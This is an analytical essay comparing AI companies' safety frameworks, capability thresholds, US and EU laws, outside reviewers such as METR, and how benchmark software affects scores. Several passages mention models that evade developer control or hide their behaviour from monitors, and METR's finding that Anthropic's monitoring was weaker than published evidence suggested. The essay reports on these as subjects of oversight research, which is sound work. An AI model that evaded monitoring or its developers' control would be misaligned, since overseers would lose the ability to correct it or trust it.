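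Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview's release anyway. Epoch AI, a research group, recounts in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that Anthropic cited a leap in hacking ability and gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Anterola and colleagues don't mention this, and it weakens their example. They write that the two models led to "divergent institutional responses", but both companies limited access to dangerous abilities, and Anthropic's limits on who could use the model were arguably stricter.

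OpenAI and Anthropic had made different commitments. OpenAI had promised in advance that a High model would have safeguards before release, so the public could have held it to that promise. Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview to everyone without breaking any cyber rule in its policy.

Anthropic was still making such decisions case by case at the end of the year. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported on 30 November that the company was holding back its newest model to develop better protections against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. This costly precaution shows that a company can act carefully without a threshold. But outsiders cannot tell from the policy what progress would be satisfactory, or whether Anthropic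 would do the same for its next model.

### A common floor for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues propose a common floor, a minimum that applies to every company and lets each be stricter, together with a shared way of measuring it. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they start from the harm that a model can be expected to add, because it allows them to put thresholds on abilities and thresholds on consequences in the same units. For each type of attack:

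expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

The added harm is the difference between this figure with AI and without it, summed over all types of attack. In one of their examples, criminals make 50,000 attempts a year to take over large companies' networks and demand a ransom. Half of the attempts succeed and each success costs $4 million, for a total of $100 billion. They assume that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would lead to 10% more attempts, and that 60% of these would succeed, the same rate as in the simulated attack. The extra attempts would then cause 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion of harm.

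The added harm across ten types of attack comes to $67.9 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves and say the figures illustrate the method and should not guide release decisions. They started from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, then picked numbers for the ten types that add up to $500 billion.

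Other reasonable choices would change the results a lot. The $12 billion counts only the harm from the extra attempts. If the model also raised the success rate of the existing 50,000 attempts from 50% to 60%, the added harm from this type of attack would be $32 billion. The 60% is uncertain too. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the chance of completing such an attack by multiplying the probabilities of its individual stages, which gave 8.4%, and they did not resolve the discrepancy.

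The formula is useful for showing that the danger depends on who can use a model as well as what it can do. In the same calculation, a model like Mythos Preview adds about $136 billion of harm if anyone can download it, $67.9 billion if anyone can use it online, and $0.3 billion if only vetted customers can. The size of these reductions is again a guess. To confirm them, auditors would need to know how often criminals pass the vetting, get around safeguards or steal a customer's account.

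The proposed trigger, much simpler than the formula, would require a company to strengthen its safeguards if its model completed the whole 32-step attack at least once in runs of up to 100 million tokens each. (Tokens are the short pieces of text a model reads and writes.) No model from before 2026 had done so. Anterola and colleagues argue that a first success is harder to dispute than a cut-off such as 5%, which someone would have to justify.

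They fix the budget because models do better when they can work for longer. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails ten times at 100 million tokens might succeed at a billion, so a company free to set its own budget could pick one at which its model fails. They also fix the software that runs the test, since it can change the score.

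A single lucky run can still trigger the rule, even though Anterola and colleagues tried to prevent this. They would calculate a confidence interval for the success rate and apply the trigger only if its lower end is above zero. With the type of interval they chose, called Clopper–Pearson, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds at least once. One success in ten runs, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25%.

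That may be the right rule, because one genuine success proves that the model can complete the attack. But the result then depends heavily on the number of runs. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten runs and a 92% chance in fifty. A company that wanted to avoid the trigger could run fewer tests, so the number must be fixed beforehand, as Anterola and colleagues propose.

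The trigger also doesn't match the harm calculation well. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from simple, high-volume crime such as email fraud, which the simulated attack doesn't test. A model that could not complete the attack at all would not set off the trigger, yet the calculation would still give $49.9 billion of added harm, about fifty times the $1 billion that Anterola and colleagues use as a reference point. They say the trigger doesn't depend on the dollar figures, and it is easier to defend on its own, as a sign that models have gained a new ability.

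The threshold of a first completed attack may already be too low to distinguish between the leading models. OpenAI has since placed Astra at its Critical level, which is well beyond that threshold. Anterola and colleagues expected this problem and suggested further levels for finding unknown flaws independently and for breaking into well-protected targets, but they did not set a pass mark for either.

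### Why biology has no floor yet

The same formula gave no usable floor for biological weapons, even though the companies' wording is more similar there. Researchers can correct a bad cybercrime estimate using records of attacks and losses, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is almost nothing to check an estimate against. All three numbers in the formula would have to come from experts' judgement about events that have not happened.

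The simulated network attack also has no biological counterpart. Anterola and colleagues looked for a test that current models have not already mastered, that several organisations have validated, and that covers the whole process. No existing test met all three conditions. The Virology Capabilities Test meets the first two but covers only part of the process. Anthropic's trials cover much more of it, but nobody else can repeat them.

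They therefore describe what a floor would look like once experts supply the missing estimates, but give no number that a company could use today. This is reasonable, because if they had picked a score on an existing test, the companies could have agreed on it without anyone knowing how much danger it represented.

### Converting the AI-research thresholds

For AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose that every company accept a threshold at which a model causes AI to progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. They don't estimate harm in this area. They take the factor of five from OpenAI and interpret OpenAI's "several months" as three.

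To compare this with Anthropic's doubling, we can measure progress in months at the normal pace. A company that moves five times as fast for three months makes 15 months of progress, 12 more than usual. Moving twice as fast for a year also adds 12 months, because the company makes 24 months of progress instead of 12. In general, moving *k* times as fast for *m* months adds (*k* − 1) × *m* months. This holds whether abilities normally grow by a fixed amount or a fixed percentage each month, because in both cases the company ends up where the trend would have taken it after *k* × *m* months.

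The match depends on some generous assumptions. If "several months" means six, OpenAI's threshold adds 24 months of progress, twice as much as Anthropic's. The match also requires equal baselines, but OpenAI uses the pace of 2024, while earlier versions of Anthropic's threshold used the average pace from 2018 to 2024. Since July, Anthropic has required a doubling of the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed significantly. If that pace was faster than the old average, Anthropic's threshold is now harder to reach than the one Anterola and colleagues converted.

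Two thresholds that add the same amount of progress can be triggered by different events. Suppose a company moves at three times the normal pace for a year. It gains 24 extra months of progress, twice what either threshold represents in the conversion, and satisfies the speed part of Anthropic's threshold. But it never reaches five times the pace, so the common floor would not apply. Anterola and colleagues deliberately chose the higher speed because it was the minimum all three companies had already accepted. As a result, a company could sustain a lower speed and make a lot of extra progress before the floor required anything.

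They tested the idea on Mythos Preview with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's models had gone from 145 to 161 points in 134 days, or about 43.6 points a year, compared with about 16.4 points a year in 2024 and early 2025. Progress up to Mythos Preview was therefore 2.7 times as fast as before, well short of five times. By the formula above, Anthropic had gained about seven extra months.

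This calculation is rough, since it relies on scores read from a chart and a baseline drawn through only two models. It also uses release dates, so a company could lower its measured pace by delaying a release. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview 134 days later, the same gain would have looked half as fast. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date a model becomes available inside the company, but companies do not always publish it.

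The measure also lags, because Anthropic could not use Mythos Preview in its research until it had built the model. Any acceleration due to Mythos Preview would show up only in its successors. By the time the floor applied, the company might already have a more powerful research assistant than the one that triggered it.

### The case against uniform thresholds

The main objection to a shared minimum standard is that the science isn't good enough yet to set one. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It stopped fixing tests in advance in 2024 because such tests might miss new dangers or give a warning too early, and because its best tests changed so often. Experience with cyber testing supports this objection. Cybench, a set of hacking exercises that several companies used, was once a natural choice for a shared threshold,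 but Anterola and colleagues rejected it because models now score about 93% on it.

This is a good argument against fixing one test for many years, but a weaker one against having a floor. A standards body could revise the floor as tests improve, much as Anthropic revised its own policy four times between April and July. The state of the science also differs between areas, so the lack of a good biological test is no reason to do without a cyber floor when a suitable test exists. Anthropic itself concedes that its flexible approach has a drawback, because one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

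Another worry is that companies will treat the agreed minimum as the most they need to do. Strong safeguards are expensive. Constantin reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in August adds about 20% in computing overhead. A company that goes beyond the minimum takes on an expense that its rivals avoid, and once everyone has agreed to the minimum, it can no longer claim that the minimum is obviously inadequate.

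The seriousness of this risk depends on how the floor compares with companies' existing promises. For AI research, the proposed floor of five times the normal pace is less strict than Anthropic's threshold of a doubling. Anthropic could cite the floor as a reason to relax its threshold, in which case the floor might do more harm than good. The risk is much smaller for cyberattacks, because Anthropic has no threshold to weaken and a company without any safety framework would have to meet a minimum for the first time. Bank regulators, who had a similar problem with banks' own risk models, also settled on a floor.

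Anterola and colleagues reply that competition already pushes thresholds down, and that outsiders can't easily show that anyone has lowered a standard when the standards were never comparable. A floor would limit how far thresholds could fall. It would also weaken the clauses that let companies relax their rules when rivals are careless, since every rival would have to meet the same minimum. Someone would have to enforce the floor, and Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that nobody currently has the power to.

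On balance, the case for a floor is strong for cyberattacks, where a shared test exists and one major company has no threshold. The case is weaker for AI research unless the floor moves closer to a doubling, and a floor for biology would be premature.

OpenAI also supports shared thresholds. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, describes a plan that would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate at each of a series of agreed limits. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. The plan does not specify where the limit would be or what a company would have to do to pass, details that the companies now fill in differently.

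## Laws and outside reviewers that rely on the companies' own frameworks

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risks of those models, and most of them have signed a code of practice that calls for a framework. The states and the EU leave each company to set its own capability thresholds, and the authorities can then hold the company to what it wrote.

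### What lawmakers fixed and what they left open

California's SB 53 puts its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

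The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this word for word. The EU's AI Act contains its rules for advanced models, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company can comply with them.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding |
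| Dangers | Weapons, unsupervised attacks and crimes, loss of control | Same as California | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and any others the company identifies |
| Thresholds | Company describes its own | Company describes its own "in detail" | Company sets its own, which must be measurable |
| Outside assessment | Company describes its approach | Company describes its approach in detail | Required, with two exceptions |
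| Who sees the framework | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The EU's AI Office in full; the public gets a summary where necessary |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover |

Differences in scope can decide whether a company has to consider a danger. Suppose a criminal directs a model throughout a ransom attack that costs hospitals $2 billion. California's definition excludes this attack because a person was in charge. The EU's category includes it because the category covers models that make large attacks easier for people to carry out. The reporting rules also differ. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody has been hurt yet, a company that follows the Code has five days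 to report the theft. In California and New York, the theft is reportable only if it leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm.

SB 53 requires a framework to cover ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, security and the use of outside assessors. The company has to describe how it "approaches" each one, so a company that rarely uses outside assessors could apparently comply by saying so. In the bill's findings, legislators wrote that developers' reporting is not consistent enough and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but they standardised the topics and deadlines, not the measurements. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, they also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

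California's attorney general can fine a company for breaking its own framework. This makes the company's promises legally binding, but it also rewards vagueness, because a promise to test "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to test at fixed intervals. Anthropic made the second kind of promise and missed a deadline. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to the main duties, whereas the EU's 3% fine would cost that company $15 million.

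New York's original bill was tougher. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She and the legislature agreed to bring it into line with California's law, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, 2026). It is hard to see how following California's law made New York's more specific about safety, since California's leaves the thresholds to the companies.

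Unlike California, New York created an office in its financial regulator that can write further rules and charge the developers for its costs. The office may add reporting and publication requirements, so it could ask for the details that legislators left out.

### The EU Code's stricter rules

The Code requires more than either state does. A company must define measurable risk tiers for each of the Code's four named dangers, based on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached. The company must also add a safety margin, and may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. The glossary defines "appropriate", which the Seoul commitments left undefined, as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk.

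Companies can still set a measurable tier at any level. For example, one company could set its tier at one success in ten runs of the simulated network attack, and another could set it at five. GPT-5.5, which succeeded twice, would reach only the first company's tier. The companies would have to justify their choices to the AI Office, which could object, but the Code doesn't contain a number for the Office to cite.

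The Code requires companies to protect their models against attackers roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Companies can replace most of the listed protections with others that achieve the same purpose, if they explain why. This is a big change for xAI, which has signed this part of the Code but whose own framework has only a single vague statement on security. A company does not have to protect a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download. This duty therefore also depends on what competitors release, which is sensible because thieves would gain little from stealing such a model.

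The rules for testing come closest to making results comparable. Testers must draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the criminals they worry about could. They must give the AI Office all relevant results, explain how they ran and scored each test, and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs per test. The office could use that information to spot a problem like the answer limit in the Alder example, but an outsider usually could not, because the public summary needs only "high-level descriptions" of the results.

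The Code also requires at least "state-of-the-art" tests, so the standard should rise as methods improve, without changes to the text. But someone has to decide what counts as state of the art. The glossary defines best practice as the methods that developers of advanced models accept as the best, and state of the art as research and technology that goes beyond best practice. If the leading companies all test badly, best practice will be a low standard.

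METR (2025) has published a free template for a framework under the Code, with example wording and placeholders. Companies that use it will have frameworks that look much more alike and are therefore easier to read side by side, but each company will still choose what to write in the placeholders.

### Who has signed and who can enforce

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Of the twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025, six are on the list: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and G42, Magic, Meta, Naver and NVIDIA are not listed. Mistral AI had signed the Seoul commitments without publishing a framework. It has signed the Code in full, although the safety chapter applies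 only to companies with the most advanced models.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as ITPro reported. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) notes that companies outside the Code give up the legal certainty it offers. Meta's refusal also makes comparison harder, because the AI Office will have to judge Meta's evidence without the structure that signatories share.

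The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Models that were already on the market when the duties began have until 2027 to comply, according to PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Final AI Code of Practice to Guide Compliance* (2025). The office can demand information, test a model, order safeguards, fine a company or have a model withdrawn. It prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and had been holding them for a year before it got its powers. These talks may well bring the companies' practices closer together, but they are private, so the public may never learn which practices the office accepted.

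The EU AI Office may also lack the staff to compare several companies' full test records, which is much more work than checking that each company has sent one. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising these models by 2030.

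### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI now has one framework for its own policy and another for legal compliance. On 28 May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is its official framework in California and the public summary of the one it must have under the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

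The two documents set very different thresholds for catastrophe. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new document includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, so its financial threshold is at least a hundred times lower. An accident that killed 200 people would count only under the new document. OpenAI took the new figures from California but left out the serious injuries that the state also counts. Its definition may still cover those injuries, because it gives the figures only as examples of severe harm.

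The thresholds barely changed, even though the bar for harm is lower. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the Preparedness Framework's High threshold is now Tier 2 and its Critical threshold is Tier 3, in almost the same words. Tier 2 for cyberattacks still refers to "reasonably hardened targets", and Tier 2 for biology still compares the model's help with the tools of 2021. One would expect a company that worries about 50 deaths to act earlier than one that worries about thousands. OpenAI could reply that the thresholds describe abilities, and that a model able to cause the smaller disaster could often cause the larger one too. This is plausible for a new disease but less plausible for a cyberattack, because $1 billion of damage is far easier to cause than $100 billion.

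Loss of control is harder to match between the two documents. The Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, while the tiers in the legal document describe a model's independence and its ability to deceive. A model reaches Tier 3 if it outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and can hide its behaviour from people who monitor it. Tier 3 does not require a fivefold increase in the pace of research, so a model could reach it without being Critical. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

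OpenAI's legal document has no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring a model after release catches influence campaigns better than testing it beforehand. This may be right, since an influence campaign depends on what many accounts do over time. Google DeepMind, however, has a capability threshold for the same danger. The Code requires measurable tiers for all four dangers it names and allows other criteria only for other dangers. Unless the full version at the AI Office contains tiers that the summary leaves out, OpenAI does not seem to meet this requirement.

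Other passages are weaker than the text they are meant to implement. Under the Code, signatories "will ensure" that independent outsiders test their models, unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from outside experts, which turns a MUST into a MAY in Bradner's terms. That sentence might satisfy California law, which requires only a description, and still fall short of the EU's requirements. The Code also excuses a company from its six-monthly report on a leading model if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed. OpenAI's version excuses it if the capabilities have not "materially" changed. These differences may just come from summarizing, but the public can see only the summary.

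Anthropic also documents its legal compliance separately from its Responsible Scaling Policy. As a signatory of the Code, it should have a measurable cyber tier in the framework it gives the AI Office, even though that policy has had no cyber threshold in 2026.

California fines a company for breaking the framework it designates under the law, and OpenAI has designated a document other than its Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI broke a stricter promise in the Preparedness Framework, the state would probably have to rely on a separate rule against materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. A company can therefore keep its ambitious promises voluntary by leaving them out of the designated framework. Fining companies for breaking any promise might be worse, because their lawyers would then have a reason to remove the ambitious ones.

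### Reviewers inside the companies

Outside reviewers with access to more than the published text could tell whether a company follows its framework, but until recently they worked under tight restrictions. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since offered outside evaluators better terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with four organisations that test or study AI models: Apollo Research,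 METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

OpenAI has given more organisations access, while Anthropic seems to have given one of them broader access. METR now works at both companies, which should help readers compare them, but the different terms make comparison harder. If METR reported a weakness in Anthropic's monitoring and none in OpenAI's, OpenAI's monitoring might be better, or the weakness might lie outside the scope that OpenAI agreed to. Readers would need to know the scope and the redactions before drawing any conclusion about which company is safer.

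Anthropic compares its METR reviewers to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. METR has similar access but less authority, because it is there at Anthropic's invitation, whereas a bank can't send its examiners away. The Code gives some protection to outside evaluators who study a model after its release. A company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules, and normally may not delay their findings for more than 30 business days.

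METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals that nobody had given them. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

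METR's reason for agreeing matters more than its agreement. If the risk is low because the models have limited abilities, the conclusion no longer holds once a more capable model arrives. If the risk were low because of good safeguards, the conclusion might hold for longer. Readers can't tell from Anthropic's claim of low risk alone which of these they are relying on.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who graded Anthropic from its published documents, as SaferAI did with its framework, couldn't have known this. But METR couldn't put a reliable number on the risk, and a review of one company's argument can't show whether a rival's models are safer.

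Such reviews can also change what a company publishes. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report, then issued a second version of the review that took account of changes Anthropic was expected to make. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists what Anthropic had provided for a previous review: five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to point out where its conclusions depend on evidence that readers can't see.

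A reviewer has to use the same procedure for every company to compare them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial of this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed the danger from AI agents that the companies used internally. Each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including the reasoning they write before answering. METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. Meta's participation is encouraging because it has not signed the EU Code. However, the trial was voluntary, and a company that expects a bad result can stay out of the next one.

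### Compulsory frameworks and comparable ones

California and New York have mainly made frameworks compulsory, which is still useful. xAI and Google DeepMind changed their frameworks in 2025 without clearly explaining why. Under California's SB 53, a covered company must now publish its reasons within 30 days of making a material change. It must also summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model, so readers can at least find each company's account in the same place and at the same time.

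Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *GPT-5.6* (2026) that Anthropic's reports on new models contain many things that OpenAI's lack. Both companies can comply with SB 53, because the law requires summaries but does not specify which tests they must include.

Tests go out of date too quickly for legislators to write thresholds into statutes, but this is only a weak argument against requiring common measurements. A regulator could require every company to run the same cyber test with the same budget and publish the result, while letting each company decide which result calls for stronger protections. The public could then see, for example, that one company strengthens its protections at two successes in ten and another at six. New York's new office may already have the power to ask for this.

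The EU comes closer to making companies' frameworks comparable, but mostly for its own officials. The AI Office receives full frameworks and detailed test records from companies that follow the Code, and it chairs a taskforce of signatories that is meant to keep their practices consistent. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code's safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations worldwide. For now the chapter sets a minimum only for how companies assess risk, but it could also set one for their thresholds if the AI Office began to reject lenient thresholds and published its reasons.

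Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress that would go further, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, giving outside review the legal backing it lacks today. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

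Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This requirement would probably do the most for comparability, because a regulator that approves one company's model and rejects another's has to explain the difference. It could hardly do so if it judged each company only by that company's own thresholds.

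## The same benchmark run by different software

A regulator that required every company to run the same cyber test would also have to specify the software that runs it. In 2023, AI researchers learned from a multiple-choice exam how much the software can affect the results.

### MMLU: one exam, three programs

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is an exam that covers 57 subjects, including law and elementary mathematics, with four possible answers to every question. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* recounts how users of the company's public ranking of AI models noticed that Meta's LLaMA model scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper.

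Meta had adapted the program written by the exam's creators at UC Berkeley, while Hugging Face used one from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research lab. To find the cause, Hugging Face ran both programs and a third, Stanford University's HELM, on the same eight models.

All three programs show the model five solved examples and then a new question, but the wording differs slightly. The original program and HELM start with a line that names the subject, but EleutherAI's program leaves that line out. HELM and EleutherAI's program put "Question:" before the question, and EleutherAI's also puts "Choices:" before the answers.

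The scoring differs much more. After reading a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose the right answer is C, and a model gives 40% to the word "The", 25% to the letter C, 20% to A, and less to B and D.

- The original program compares only the four letters. C has the highest probability of the four, so the model gets the point.
- HELM takes the token that the model would actually write. Here that is "The", so the model gets nothing.
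- EleutherAI's program, in the version Hugging Face used, compares whole answers, each made up of a letter and the text after it. It combines the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, which amounts to multiplying them. If the model gives C's text a 30% chance of following the letter, the whole answer gets 0.25 × 0.3 = 7.5%. If A's text has a 60% chance, that answer gets 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%. The program records A, and the model gets nothing.

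Hugging Face's results, converted to percentages, were as follows.

| Model | Original | HELM | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama 7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

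The original program's scores and HELM's differed by at most 2.4 points for every model. EleutherAI's program scored the largest LLaMA model about 15 points lower than the original program did, and the smallest Falcon model almost 10 points higher. It also ranked Falcon 40B first instead of third.

The weakest models scored higher with EleutherAI's method, perhaps because they had not learned to answer with a letter. Their scores on the original program are close to the 25% expected from guessing. Comparing whole answers may have revealed some knowledge that their letter choices didn't.

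EleutherAI's developers then rewrote their MMLU test to match the original, and Hugging Face began to rerun every model on its leaderboard. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), which some of the EleutherAI developers co-wrote, describes the wider problem. Researchers who adopt a test usually have to rewrite its code for their own systems, and they lose details when they do. For example, an MMLU score changes by several points depending on whether the program averages over all the questions or over the 57 subjects.

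Biderman and colleagues also showed that there may be no neutral way to present a question. When they listed the answer options in the prompts for a multiple-choice science test, Mixtral 8x7B's score rose from 56.7% to 81.3%, while Falcon 7B's fell from 40.2% to 25.9%.

### HELM's standard method

Stanford's researchers responded in 2024 by testing the major models themselves. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang complained that developers used unusual prompts and often didn't publish enough detail for anyone to repeat their tests. Google, for instance, had compared its Gemini Ultra model's score of 90.0% with the 86.4% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4. Gemini Ultra had used a special method that had it reason before answering, while GPT-4 had been given the usual five examples in its prompt. When Gemini Ultra was also given five examples, it scored 83.7%.

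HELM gave almost every model the same prompt, with the same five examples for each subject, and required the model to write the letter of its answer. Mai and Liang published every prompt and every response. Most of the HELM scores were close to the developers' own, and the largest gap among 25 models was 5.0 points.

Eight of the models were available only through their developers' online services, and all eight scored lower in HELM's tests than their developers had reported, by 3.1 points on average. The 17 models that anyone could download scored an average of 0.5 points higher than reported. The developers of the first eight may have chosen methods that favored their models, or HELM's standard prompt may have suited those models badly.

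The second explanation has some support, because Mai and Liang had to make exceptions for Anthropic's models. Claude 2 accepted only prompts in a particular format. Claude 3 tended to answer in full sentences, which HELM would have marked wrong, so they added an instruction to answer with a single letter. Without that instruction, the procedure would have been more uniform, but the scores would have been a worse measure of what Claude 3 knew.

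### Four prompts for GPQA-Diamond

Multiple-choice tests are less sensitive to such details now. Epoch AI compared how four popular software libraries run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Each library has its own prompt and its own way of presenting the options. Two prompts tell the model to think step by step, and two specify the exact format of the last line. The default temperature, which controls how random the answers are, is 0 in one library, 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the other.

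Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, and got average scores from 74% to 80%. This difference was not statistically significant. For a score of 77% on 198 questions, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198) ≈ 0.059,

or about 6 points either way. The highest and lowest scores were only 12 questions apart. The margin for the difference between two separate results is larger, about 8 points. It should be somewhat smaller here because every run used the same questions, but Epoch AI saw differences of this size even when it repeated a run without changing anything.

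The prompt could still have an effect of two or three points that such a small test can't detect. Cutting the margin of error to 3 points would take about 800 questions. This matters for current rankings because the best models have very similar scores. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, six models from three companies score between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA-Diamond. The best and worst are about seven questions apart, so the order could easily be due to chance or to settings.

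### Scaffolds and agents

Software can affect the result at many more points when the model works as an agent. An exam program gives the model each question once, while a scaffold (which many researchers call a harness) acts at every step of a run that may take hours. According to *MedicalHarness* (2026), the scaffold controls what information the model receives, how its actions take effect and when the run ends.

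For several years, the best-known test of coding agents was SWE-bench Verified. It consists of 500 real problems from twelve open-source Python projects. The model gets a project's code and a description of a problem, and has to change the code to fix it. It succeeds if the changed code passes tests that the model can't see.

Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold changed GPT-5's score on this benchmark by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15. Older models' scores could change even more. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) got 33% from a version of DeepSeek R1, while its developer had reported 57.6% with another scaffold. They found that some models often failed a task because they didn't call the scaffold's tools correctly, so the score partly measured whether the developer had trained the model on similar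 tools.

Companies have also run different numbers of tasks. OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because it could not get the others to run reliably. A model that passed 75% of those 477 would have scored between 71.6% and 76.2% on the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 it passed. The effect is probably much smaller in practice. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks and calculated that this changes GPT-5 Mini's score by only 0.1 points.

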